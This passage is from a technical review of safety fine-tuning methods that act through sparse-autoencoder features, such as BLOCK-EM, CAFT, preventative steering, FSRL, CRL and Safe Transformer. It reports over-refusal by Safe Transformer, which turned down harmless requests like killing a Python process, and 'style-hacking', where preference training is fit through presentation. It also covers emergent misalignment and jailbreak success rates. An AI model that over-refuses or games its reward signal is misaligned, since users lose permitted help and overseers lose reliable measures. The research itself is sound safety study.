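This replaces a calculation that takes more compute. An earlier method, token-level DPO (TDPO), compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word at each position and sums the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over the response. For a Gemma response of 1,024 tokens, this involves about 262 million probabilities. In the SAE, fewer than 50 of 16,000 features are strongly active. Yin and colleagues also compute the reference model's values once before training and store them.

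They also prove that the squared difference in features sets an upper limit on the KL divergence at each token if the SAE reconstructs the final layer accurately and the two models' outputs are close. But D averages over tokens first, so if a feature rises on one token and falls by the same amount on another, the changes cancel out.

Yin and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 Turbo compare FPO's answers with those of models trained in other ways. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons that FPO won, where 50 is a tie. SFT is the model before preference training, TDPO-2 is the stronger version of TDPO, and SimPO is a simpler method that uses no reference model. The adjusted figures correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

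| Opponent | Gemma-2-2B | Adjusted | Gemma-2-9B | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.1 | 54.7 | 52.4 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 50.8 | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| TDPO-2 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 49.9 | 50.2 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 51.1 | 51.8 | 50.2 |

Yin and colleagues' main claim is that FPO raises win rate by over 5 percentage points. That figure seems to come from its 55.1 per cent win rate against the SFT model, which had no preference training. After the correction for length, FPO leads the other methods in the table by at most 1.7 points. With 805 questions, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.8 points, so FPO roughly matches the other methods and its leads could be chance.

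The saving in GPU memory is clearer. FPO used 17.6 per cent less than TDPO-2 and about as much as SimPO. However, FPO needs an existing SAE, and its precomputation takes extra time. TDPO-2 and FPO were almost equal in the diversity of their output and in the share of pairs where the model gave the preferred response a higher probability (64.2 and 64.1 per cent).

Yin and colleagues got their best results with a single SAE at the last layer of Gemma-2-2B. When they added constraints at the first and a middle layer, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 64.1 to 51.4 per cent, close to chance.

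These experiments test preference quality, diversity and memory use, but not whether a person can interpret the update. The constraint applies to the most active features, regardless of their labels, and does not limit which weights may change. FPO's main version therefore uses SAE features only as an efficient summary of the model's state.

In a smaller experiment, Yin and colleagues did select features by subject, choosing up to 50 for a domain. They retrained Gemma-2-2B with the constraint applied to those features. Jailbreak attempts succeeded 30 per cent of the time without the constraint, 5 per cent with harmful features constrained and 80 per cent with safety features constrained.

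The last result may arise because the constraint keeps features at their old values. If the model can only learn to refuse by strengthening its safety features, constraining them prevents the improvement. Yin and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeeded before preference training, so 80 per cent may be close to the original rate. The experiment suggests that constraining a feature and training through it can have opposite effects, and that a developer who wants more refusals should constrain the harmful features.

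### Keeping training away from unwanted concepts

Several methods take this reverse approach and specify what training should not use. Researchers have mostly tested them on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as giving incorrect financial advice, also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. These tests measure whether the methods protect a model that is already safe, so they provide little evidence about teaching an unsafe model to refuse.

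Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize changes in a small set of SAE features. They first find features whose average activity changes when a model becomes misaligned. They keep those that can cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one. The penalty for a feature that rises with misalignment is max(0, z − z₀)², where z is the feature's activation during training and z₀ is its activation in the frozen original model. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the penalty is max(0, z₀ − z)². The penalty is zero at the start of training and applies only to the selected features, which avoids the main problem with the SAILS formula.

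After ordinary training on bad financial advice, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to 40 per cent of unrelated test prompts. Penalizing 20 features with λ = 1,000 reduced the rate to 21 per cent, with almost no incoherent answers. At λ = 100,000 the rate fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of bad advice, an intermediate λ of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by a relative 4.14 per cent.

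The choice of features mattered. Penalizing random features, or those with the largest change in average activity, gave at best a partial reduction. SAILS selects features by average difference alone, as the second of these controls does.

With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suspected that later layers were bypassing the constraint at layer 20, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. When they searched layer 20 again, they found new features that could control the misaligned behaviour, and penalizing these as well kept the misalignment rate lower. Blocking 20 features leaves the rest of the layer unconstrained, so training can produce the same behaviour through other features. A frozen B has the opposite limitation, because the adapter can use only the directions on the list, even when the task requires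 others.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a projection instead of a penalty. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as removing the part of the residual stream that lies in an unwanted concept's subspace, during both the forward and backward passes. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for that subspace, each activation h becomes h − VVᵀh. Because the model cannot use the concept to lower its loss, the gradient does not push the model to strengthen it at the projected layer. The developer removes the projection after training, so the concept is available again in the deployed model.

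Ablating one concept can damage others whose directions overlap with it. In the toy dictionary, "chemistry" is (0, 1, 0) and "personal data" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Ablating "personal data" turns a chemistry-only activation into (0, 0.64, −0.48), removing about a third of its chemistry component and adding a negative "French text" component. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) changes the weight gradients instead of removing the representation, so any useful information along the direction remains available to the model.

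*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. It also reports a better balance between misalignment and task performance, but notes that CAFT requires training an SAE and interpreting its features for each model. The timing of the ablation may also matter. In one case described in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), setting four SAE features to zero only during text generation left an unwanted behaviour at 88 per cent, while doing so during fine-tuning reduced it to zero, with a modest loss of programming ability. The method in that experiment is called "Circuit Ablation Fine-Tuning", so it may differ from Casademunt and colleagues' version.

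Preventative steering (Chen et al., 2025) adds the unwanted concept during training instead of removing it. The developer computes a persona vector v, the difference in mean activations between responses that show a trait and responses that do not. During fine-tuning, each activation h at a chosen layer becomes h + εv, where ε sets the strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fitting the training data requires less change in the weights toward it. The developer stops adding v after training. The method does not need a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the vector's label comes from the prompts used to produce the two sets of responses.

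Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method independently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses with an "evil" persona, and a judge model scored the trait in the resulting models from 0 to 100. With moderately evil data, the score was 34.3 after ordinary training and 1.3 with preventative steering. With strongly evil data, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait, so the protection depends on the vector's direction. Their gradient measurements partly explain this dependence, since ordinary training pushed activations further along v and adding v reversed the push.

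To see whether the model could still learn a harmless habit from the same data, they rewrote the evil responses in capital letters. Ordinary training on this data gave an evil score of 91.9 and 99.4 per cent capitals. Preventative steering, using a vector meant to target only the persona, reduced the evil score to 37.5 but also reduced capitals to 50.8 per cent. Stronger steering stopped nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

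Direct comparisons do not settle which approach is best. Riché and colleagues tested CAFT and preventative steering on nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait, using models from five families. On average, preventative steering gave a better balance between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one, but the averages have wide confidence intervals and the results varied greatly between combinations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM did better than preventative steering across their six kinds of bad advice, but they did not test CAFT. Each group was also proposing a method of its own.

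## Training only the features themselves

Feature-only training leaves all of the model's original weights unchanged, whereas SAILS, FPO and the ablation methods let training change the weights but limit the change in some way. It trains a separate network, the adapter, which takes an activation inside the model as input and turns individual SAE features up or down. A developer can log these adjustments for every token, so the record of what training changed is already expressed in features.

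Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, call their version Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL). They applied it to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using general preference data not focused on safety. They present FSRL as a tool for diagnosing what preference training teaches a model and do not claim that it rivals full fine-tuning. Their results still bear on safety fine-tuning because the experiment optimizes an entire training objective only through named features.

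### How the adapter changes a token

FSRL works at a single layer, layer 12 in both models. Let x be a token's activation there and f its list of SAE feature activations. The adapter computes a score for every feature, z = W_a x + b_a, and passes each score through a soft threshold:

v_i = sign(z_i) · max(0, |z_i| − τ_i).

The threshold τ_i is positive, and training adjusts it along with W_a and b_a. If the score lies between −τ_i and τ_i, the feature stays as it was. A score above this range raises the feature and a score below it lowers the feature. FSRL then adds v to f, replaces any negative results with zero to get a new list f′, and changes the activation to

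x + W_dec(f′ − f).

Only the difference f′ − f passes through the decoder, so the part of x that the SAE cannot reconstruct stays in place.

In the toy dictionary, the activation (3, 1.2, 1.6) has "declining a request" active at 3, "personal data" at 2 and "chemistry" at 0. If every threshold is 0.5 and the adapter's scores for these features are 1.5, −3 and 0.3, the soft threshold turns the scores into 1, −2.5 and 0. "Declining a request" rises to 4 and "chemistry" stays at 0. "Personal data" would fall to −0.5, so FSRL sets it to 0, a change of −2 instead of −2.5. The decoded correction is 1 × (1, 0, 0) − 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1, −1.2, −1.6), and the new activation is (4, 0, 0).

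Despite its name, FSRL learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. It uses the SimPO loss and adds a sparsity penalty. With p for the prompt, the total is

−log σ(β log π(y⁺|p)/|y⁺| − β log π(y⁻|p)/|y⁻| − γ) + α‖v‖₁.

The constant γ is the margin by which the preferred response should lead. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and γ to 5. With these values, the preference loss is 5.0 when the model gives both responses the same average log-probability per token, and about 2.6 when the preferred response leads by 0.25. The last term is α times the sum of the absolute adjustments. In the worked example that sum is 3.5, so the token contributes 0.35 with the 2B model's α of 0.1.

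Without the penalty, FSRL could almost certainly add any vector to the activation, because the SAE for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 decoder directions and the activation has only 2,304 dimensions. The adapter's matrix W_a therefore holds about 151 million numbers, or roughly 6 per cent of the model's size, compared with the 0.24 per cent that SAILS trains. FSRL is restricted because it acts at one layer and every feature it moves adds to the loss.

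### An input-dependent low-rank update

Ferrao and colleagues prove that the correction has the form of a LoRA update. Suppose k features pass their thresholds at some token. Let D hold their k decoder directions as columns, and let R hold the matching rows of W_a. For small changes in x, the same features stay past their thresholds, and the correction is DRx plus a constant. D plays the part of B in LoRA and R the part of A. When the next weight matrix W reads the changed activation, it returns

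W(x + DRx + c) = (W + WDR)x + Wc,

which is what a matrix with an added update of rank k or less would return, apart from a constant. In the worked example k is 2. In the trained adapters it averages 95 for the 2B model and 58 for the 9B model, well above the rank of 16 in SAILS.

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one named feature and stays fixed during training. This makes FSRL easier to interpret than SAILS, where PCA blends features before training and B may then drift. R still has no labels, so nobody can tell in advance which inputs will trigger an adjustment, although the log records this afterwards.

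The equivalence holds for one token at a time. Different tokens move different features, so D and R change with the input, while an ordinary LoRA adapter uses the same B and A for every token. The proof also assumes a network without residual connections. In a real transformer, the residual stream carries the correction past the next matrix as well as into it, and changing that matrix alone would not reproduce this.

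Ferrao and colleagues use a theorem that LoRA can match any target model of the same architecture if its rank is high enough, but they acknowledge that this may require adapters at every layer. An adapter at layer 12 receives only that layer's activation, so it applies the same correction when different computations in earlier layers produce the same activation. It also cannot respond to anything the model computes in later layers. This could matter for refusals in Gemma-2-2B, where Wang and colleagues found that safe and unsafe examples separate almost completely only from layer 15 onward. Ferrao and colleagues tried layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 and chose layer 12 because it gave the lowest preference loss, but a later layer may work best for refusals.

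### Preference loss and capability

The comparison models were fully fine-tuned with SimPO, so every weight could change. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K has school math problems. Higher is better for every measure except the preference loss.

| Model | Training | Loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
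|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None further | 6.99 | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None further | 6.09 | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 |

FSRL fits the preference data. On the 2B model, it achieves about 92 per cent of full training's reduction in loss, and on the 9B model its loss is lower than full training's. For the 2B model, one pass through the data with FSRL took about 50 minutes and 52 GB of memory, compared with 105 minutes and 93 GB for full training.

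The drawback of FSRL is a loss of mathematical ability. Ferrao and colleagues point out that the 2B model keeps more of this ability under FSRL than under full training, but both versions lost over 46 of their 53 points, so something in the shared recipe evidently damaged the model under both methods. On the 9B model, only FSRL destroyed the ability, but the fully trained version is a public release by SimPO's developers rather than a model Ferrao and colleagues trained. The 78-point difference therefore reflects both the feature constraint and a different training run.

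The MMLU scores are hard to interpret as measures of knowledge. The unmodified 2B model's score of 30 is close to the 25 expected from guessing, but Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) measured 52.06 for the same model in *Control Reinforcement Learning*. They also found that it often answers with a stray symbol instead of one of the four letters, and that allowing only the letters raised its score to about 55. The increases in the table may therefore reflect better formatting more than better knowledge, with both full training and FSRL.

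An earlier version of FSRL suggests that the collapse in mathematics is avoidable. It used a different SAE for Gemma-2-2B and did not replace negative feature values with zero. Its loss was 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58, but it scored 44.05 on GSM8K instead of 7.05. It also adjusted an average of 360 features per token, compared with 95. Ferrao and colleagues abandoned that SAE because its features had no published descriptions, without which they could not have analysed the result. Since the SAE and the treatment of negative values changed together, it is unclear which caused the drop in mathematics. The SAE with published descriptions may simply have been worse for this purpose.

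None of these tests includes harmful requests. The models had already learned to refuse such requests before FSRL began, and nobody checked whether they still did afterward. The results measure a loss of capability, and a developer cannot infer from them how well an unsafe model would learn to refuse through its features.

Refusal may be an easier target than general preferences. Ferrao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones by their activations, and on 200 examples it was right only 54.75 per cent of the time at the best layer. Adding one fixed vector to every token lowered the preference loss only from 6.99 to 5.39. General preferences evidently do not depend on a single direction. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals produced by safety training largely do, so a feature adapter might need far fewer and smaller adjustments to produce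 them.

### What the adapter had learned

Ferrao and colleagues used the log of adjustments to examine how FSRL had lowered the loss. They had a language model, DeepSeek V3, sort the published feature descriptions into categories. These included "alignment", which covers subjects such as ethics, honesty, harm and refusal, and "style", which covers punctuation, lists, headings and other aspects of presentation. In the 2B model, the adapter reduced the alignment share of active features from 22.8 per cent to about 13 per cent and raised the style share from 19.4 per cent to about 50 per cent. In the 9B model, the alignment share fell from 19.2 to about 9 per cent and the style share rose from 11.7 to about 42 per cent.

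A feature can be active often without affecting the result, so they also removed the adapter's adjustments to one category of features at a time and measured the preference loss again.

| Adjustments removed | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Alignment and style | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

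Removing the style adjustments from the 2B model undid 58 per cent of the improvement, compared with 1 per cent for the alignment adjustments. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the model fits the preference data by changing how it presents its answers. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and between five and six times as much in the 9B model.

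One of the researchers checked a sample of 300 descriptions for each category and model, and disagreed with nearly half of DeepSeek's alignment labels. If all the mislabelled features had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3. A more serious limit is that style explains much less of the larger model's improvement. Removing the style adjustments undid only 21 per cent of it, and over half remained when both categories were removed. Most of what the 9B adapter learned therefore lies in features in neither category.

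The adapter also damaged the model's writing. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers, FSRL cut the 9B model's length-corrected win rate from 34.71 to 0.20 per cent and the 2B model's from 8.48 to 0.98 per cent. Sample answers ran words together without spaces and scattered asterisks and underscores through the text. The same five features topped the list of adjustments for questions about Broadway actors, the names of American states and the music of the 1920s, and the highest of them carried a label about legal proceedings. A reader could have seen from the log that the adapter did much the same thing whatever the question, but could not have predicted the missing spaces.

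Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not use style features. The win rate rose to 5.57 per cent for the 9B model and 2.93 per cent for the 2B model, recovering about a sixth and a quarter of FSRL's losses respectively. The new answers mostly had normal spacing and grammar. The GSM8K mathematics score rose from 0.00 to 18.57 in the 9B model but fell from 7.05 to 1.97 in the 2B model. Style features account for about half of all feature activation in the 2B model and 16 to 21 per cent in the 9B model, so Ferrao and colleagues suspect that these features affect much more than style in the 2B model. The 2B adapter also fit the preferences much less well without them, with a loss of 3.90.

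They blame the poor writing partly on SimPO, which has no penalty for moving far from the original model. Full SimPO training usually leaves models coherent, but they did not run AlpacaEval on their own 2B model trained with full SimPO, and its math performance had also collapsed. They also did not test FSRL with a penalty on distance from the original model. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage comes from the features and how much from the training objective.

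In safety fine-tuning, a feature-only update can lower the loss for the wrong reason. For example, training on a refusal dataset might reward features for apologies or short answers, and a developer could mistake the low loss for success. The developer can notice this in the log and test it by masking a category of features, but in these experiments neither was enough to repair the model.

### Scaling features or choosing one at a time

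A much simpler adapter than FSRL's learns a single multiplier s_i for each feature, which changes the feature's activation from f_i to s_i f_i. In the toy example, multipliers of 4/3 for "declining a request" and 0 for "personal data" also turn (3, 1.2, 1.6) into (4, 0, 0). For an SAE with 16,000 features, the whole update is a list of 16,000 numbers that a person could sort and read from the top. A feature's label would also describe when its adjustment happens, because a multiplier has an effect only where its feature is already active. This is not true of FSRL, because its scores come from the unlabelled matrix W_a.

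The same property is also the design's main weakness. If the "declining a request" feature is inactive on a harmful prompt, no multiplier can switch it on, and it receives no training signal from that example. A model that has never learned to refuse may need such a feature. Multipliers could strengthen the features that represent harm in the prompt, but later layers would have to turn that into a refusal. The design is at an early stage and has no benchmark results to show how serious this weakness is.

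Cho and colleagues' Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) instead makes the log as simple as possible. The language model stays frozen, and at each token a small network reads the activation at one layer and picks one SAE feature. CRL then adds that feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a constant c, to the activation. It can only amplify features. Reinforcement learning trains the small network, rewarding correct answers or, on safety tasks, responses that a classifier identifies as refusals.

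On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, CRL raised the share that Gemma-2-2B refused from 41.46 to 49.12 per cent. The evidence that the learned choice of features helps is weak. Amplifying random features gave 45.35 per cent, and the trained network scored only about one point higher than always amplifying the most active one, which needs no training and gave 48.03. The unsteered model's score had a standard deviation of 9.05 points across three runs, which is larger than the gain. The classifier that supplied the reward also scored the test, which probably inflates the result, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

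Another experiment applied CRL to Llama-3.1-8B, which initially refused almost no harmful requests. CRL raised its HarmBench score from 0.71 to 6.07 per cent. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching an unsafe model to refuse through its features, but the model still answered nearly all the harmful requests.

Steering several layers at once worked much better, and Gemma-2-2B refused 87.14 per cent of requests. Cho and colleagues say that steering only one layer gives up 38 points in exchange for clean attribution, because each token's change then has one named cause. All versions of CRL use the same kind of features, so the loss comes from limiting the log to one entry per token, and a longer log might still be readable. The multi-layer version also has more opportunity to exploit the classifier that scores it.

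The capability results look better than FSRL's, but Cho and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark, and a deployed model would need one that works on every kind of request. GSM8K rose by 1.03 points and MMLU by 3.31, although all but 0.36 points of the MMLU gain came from answering in the right format. When they used the MMLU network on GSM8K, the score was 31.01. They count this as a loss of 10.31 points, against a baseline of about 41, but in their main results they report 54.62 for the unsteered model, which would make the loss 23.6 points.

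The HarmBench network was not tested on mathematics or general knowledge, so any loss of capability from its extra refusals is unknown. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal using harmless prompts that look dangerous, it scored 86.35, the same as the unsteered model in the main results. A network trained to reduce over-refusal raised the score to 87.62 on Gemma-2-2B but lowered it from 61.27 to 59.37 on Llama-3.1-8B.

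### An explicit safety bit

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reduces the readable part of the model to one bit. A module inserted halfway through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct processes the whole prompt and sets this safety bit to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The upper layers receive it, along with some unlabelled bits that mostly affect wording, and answer or refuse accordingly. A person can read the safety bit or set it by hand.

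Training has two stages. In the first, the new module learns to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. The second uses 9,000 ordinary prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the bit is 1 and a stock refusal when it is 0. Since the prompt is the same in both cases, the upper layers depend on the bit to select the response. This stage also trains ordinary LoRA adapters in the upper layers without restricting them to readable directions, so Safe Transformer is not feature-only training. It also does not use an SAE. The bit shows whether the model has classified a request as unsafe, but not which concept led to that classification.

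Feng and colleagues report that attacks on Safe Transformer succeeded 0 to 0.7 per cent of the time on two of their three sets of harmful questions. On the third, AdversarialQA, attacks that append a misleading suffix succeeded up to 20.4 per cent of the time. The average across all sets and attacks was about 2.2 per cent, compared with 24.13 per cent for the original model and 16.59 per cent for a fine-tuned comparison model. The comparison model was trained only on helpful answers, while Safe Transformer was also trained on 18,000 unsafe prompts, so the experiment does not show that a safety bit works better than ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same prompts.

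Much of the low attack rate comes from refusing too readily. On XSTest, Safe Transformer refused 99.5 per cent of the harmful prompts but answered only about 32 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 94.8 per cent for the original model. It refused, for instance, to explain how to kill a Python process. Its scores on ordinary tasks also fell, from 46.2 to 41.7 on MMLU and from 36.1 to 24.0 on GSM8K. The comparison model, which learned from the same helpful answers, scored 33.6 on GSM8K, so most of the drop from 36.1 comes from the new module and its training.

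The bit makes the over-refusal easy to locate. When Feng and colleagues set it to 1 by hand, the model answered 95.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts, about as many as the original. The upper layers could still help, so the classifier was causing the over-refusal. It had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out examples from its own training sources, where harmless prompts rarely contain words like "kill". A developer could retrain only the classifier on harder examples. With the bit at 1, however, the model refused only 39 per cent of the harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before training, so nearly all of the added safety depends on the classifier being right.

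## Measuring how interpretable the result is

A feature adapter such as FSRL records named adjustments that a person can read, whereas a low-rank adapter leaves only two matrices, even if it started from labelled directions, as in SAILS. To judge whether such a low-rank adapter is still interpretable, a developer has to check how far training rotated the matrix B away from those directions, whether the starting labels were right, and whether they still hold in the trained model.

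### How far training turns the adapter

Principal angles measure the tilt between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the dimensions run out. K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, gives the standard formula. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, cos θᵢ is the i-th singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂. The Grassmann distance combines the angles, in radians, into one number:

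√(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θᵣ²).

If training turns the basis vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) of a plane in four dimensions into (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), then Q₁ᵀQ₂ has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The angles are therefore 36.9 and 53.1 degrees, or 0.64 and 0.93 radians, and the distance is √(0.41 + 0.86), or about 1.13. Two planes at right angles in every direction would be √2 × π/2 ≈ 2.22 apart. For the 16-dimensional subspaces of SAILS, the maximum distance is 4 × π/2, or about 6.28, and two random subspaces in Gemma-2-2B would be about 6.0 apart.

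The average of cos²θ over the angles is the share of the original subspace that remains. In the example, this is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5. Wang and colleagues report the distance and an angle for each model. The last column below converts that angle into a share, assuming all 16 angles are equal.

| Model | Training | Grassmann distance | Angle | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Initialization-only | 3.27 | 40.76° | 57% |
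| Gemma-2-2B | With penalty | 0.82 | 10.19° | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Initialization-only | 4.03 | 53.67° | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | With penalty | 1.01 | 13.42° | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Initialization-only | 3.52 | 44.15° | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 0.88 | 11.04° | 96% |

The paper does not define its angle, but the reported values are consistent with an average of the 16 principal angles. Sixteen equal angles of 40.76 degrees would give a distance of 2.85, so the reported 3.27 implies that the actual angles varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 23 degrees. Some directions must have stayed close to where they started while others moved a long way. With a list of the individual angles, a developer could judge how much of the starting subspace is still usable. The paper also gives only one figure per model, although each model has adapters in four or five layers.

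With initialization-only training, B kept between a third and three fifths of its original subspace, compared with less than 1 per cent for a random subspace. Wang and colleagues call the movement "beneficial refinement rather than interpretability failure" and point to this version's higher safety rate. That suggests the movement was useful, but it isn't evidence of what the new directions mean.

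The movement of B during training also weakens the link between the recovery theorems and the trained model. The theorems' error E equals √(2 × the sum of sin²θ), which is about 3.7 for Gemma-2-2B, 3.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.6 for Gemma-2-9B if the angles are equal. Even if the SAE had found the true safety subspace perfectly, training would have moved B about that far from it. Under the theorems, the single-direction method has an error of 3.87. Starting from an accurate subspace may still help training, but the final adapter's safety cannot come from lying in an accurately recovered subspace.

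All six penalized values are one quarter of their unpenalized counterparts to the printed precision, though the paper describes them only as "∼1/4". If the penalty shrank every principal angle by the same factor, the distance and the average angle would shrink together, so the table would contain only three independent matches, one per model. There is still no obvious reason for three models of different sizes to agree so closely, and a replication that published every angle would help explain it.

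### Why low drift is not enough

Grassmann distance compares the spaces that the columns span, so it doesn't detect changes to individual columns that leave the space the same. Suppose B starts with a column labeled "declining a request" at (1, 0, 0) and one labeled "chemistry" at (0, 1, 0), and training turns them into (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Each column has turned by 45 degrees and no longer matches its label, but both pairs span the same plane, so the distance is zero.

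Adapters with quite different columns of B can produce the same model behaviour, because replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the update BA unchanged. A developer who wants directions that do not depend on the choice of M can take the singular value decomposition of BA. This gives one set of perpendicular output directions, ordered by how strongly the update uses them, which the developer can then compare with the labelled features.

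In SAILS the columns have no single label at the start either, because PCA mixes the selected features. If the pool holds about 4,900 features per layer, 16 components are unlikely to carry 80 per cent of its variance, judging by measurements of other dictionaries. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the variance along successive components of the decoder falls as a power law, with exponents between 0.54 and 0.72. At those exponents, with 2,304 components as in Gemma-2-2B, the first 16 would carry 8 to 17 per cent of the variance, and reaching 80 per cent would take more than 1,000.

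*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) also found a power law, which was steeper for SAE features than for raw activations, so decoder directions cluster to some extent. Both works describe whole dictionaries. Features chosen for their link to safety could cluster more tightly than the rest, but they would have to do so by a factor of five or more.

A much smaller pool would explain the figure. If 20 selected directions are nearly perpendicular, each component accounts for about a twentieth of the variance, and 16 of them account for 80 per cent. A pool that small would also help interpretability, since a person can read 20 labels. Anyone with the list of selected features could check this in minutes, because the SAEs are public.

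*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of decoder directions that are roughly negatives of each other. PCA places each such pair on a single axis, so the mixing could also make one column stand for both a concept and its opposite. The sign that A supplies for each input would then determine which of the two the adapter adds.

### Whether the labels are right

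Wang and colleagues say that overly broad labels have high recall but poor precision. Suppose a feature is active on 100 passages in a collection, and 90 of them concern data privacy. The label "data privacy" then has a recall of 90 per cent. If the collection holds 1,000 passages about data privacy, the feature is inactive on 910 of them, and the label's precision is 9 per cent. The feature may track something narrower, such as cookie notices, and a developer who trusted the label would overestimate what the adapter covers.

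The SAILS pipeline has no step that would catch this. The language model that classifies features as safety-related is given only the published explanation, not the passages on which the feature is active, so it accepts any wrong label that mentions ethics or privacy. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and graded the kinds of evidence used to support feature labels. They consider support weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature. For moderate support, the label must predict whether the feature is active on unseen passages, including passages where it is inactive. For stronger support, the label must also predict correctly on near misses and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

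They also separate descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what the feature contributes to the output. SAILS needs the second kind because the columns of B write to the residual stream, but labels derived from activating passages are the first kind. For example, a feature may be active when a user asks for someone's home address, but adding it through the adapter might make the model talk about addresses instead of declining. A developer can test a label by adding the feature's direction while the model processes ordinary prompts and checking whether a reader who sees only the label can predict how the output changes.

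### Testing what the features do

Wang and colleagues' main evidence that their features affect behaviour comes from a test on the original Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the activations of 50 of these features, all from layer 15, by a factor γ while the model answered harmful prompts. They then scored the toxicity of the answers with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. Toxicity fell from 0.42 with the activations unchanged to 0.28 at γ = 2.5, and it rose above 0.42 when they suppressed the features.

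Setting the features to zero made the model produce incoherent text, which scored as less toxic than its fluent answers at γ = 0.5. The same passage says that toxicity falls steadily as γ rises from 0 to 2.5, which cannot be right if toxicity is higher at 0.5 than at 0. The preprint by Wang and colleagues claims a steady fall without mentioning the incoherence. Removing features that carried only safety concepts should not affect grammar, so these 50 features also seem to contribute a good deal to general text generation.

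Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of refusal. Perspective API rates how offensive the language is, so polite instructions for smuggling drugs may score low. Wang and colleagues also do not report a control with 50 random features. In Cho and colleagues' refusal experiment, amplifying random features produced about half the gain that the trained choice of features did, so without this control we do not know how much of Wang and colleagues' effect is specific to the features they used.

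How the edit is applied can also distort the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change in the features, as FSRL does. This keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues describe rebuilding the activation through the decoder, which could discard that part. But reconstruction error alone would not make toxicity rise when the edit goes in one direction and fall when it goes in the other, so the features probably do influence toxicity as a group.

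An edit can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of a direction with two parts, one that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying the direction's value from one input to another changes the answer through a route that the unedited model never uses. Removing a feature that the model does use can also change nothing, when the model has several routes to the same behaviour.

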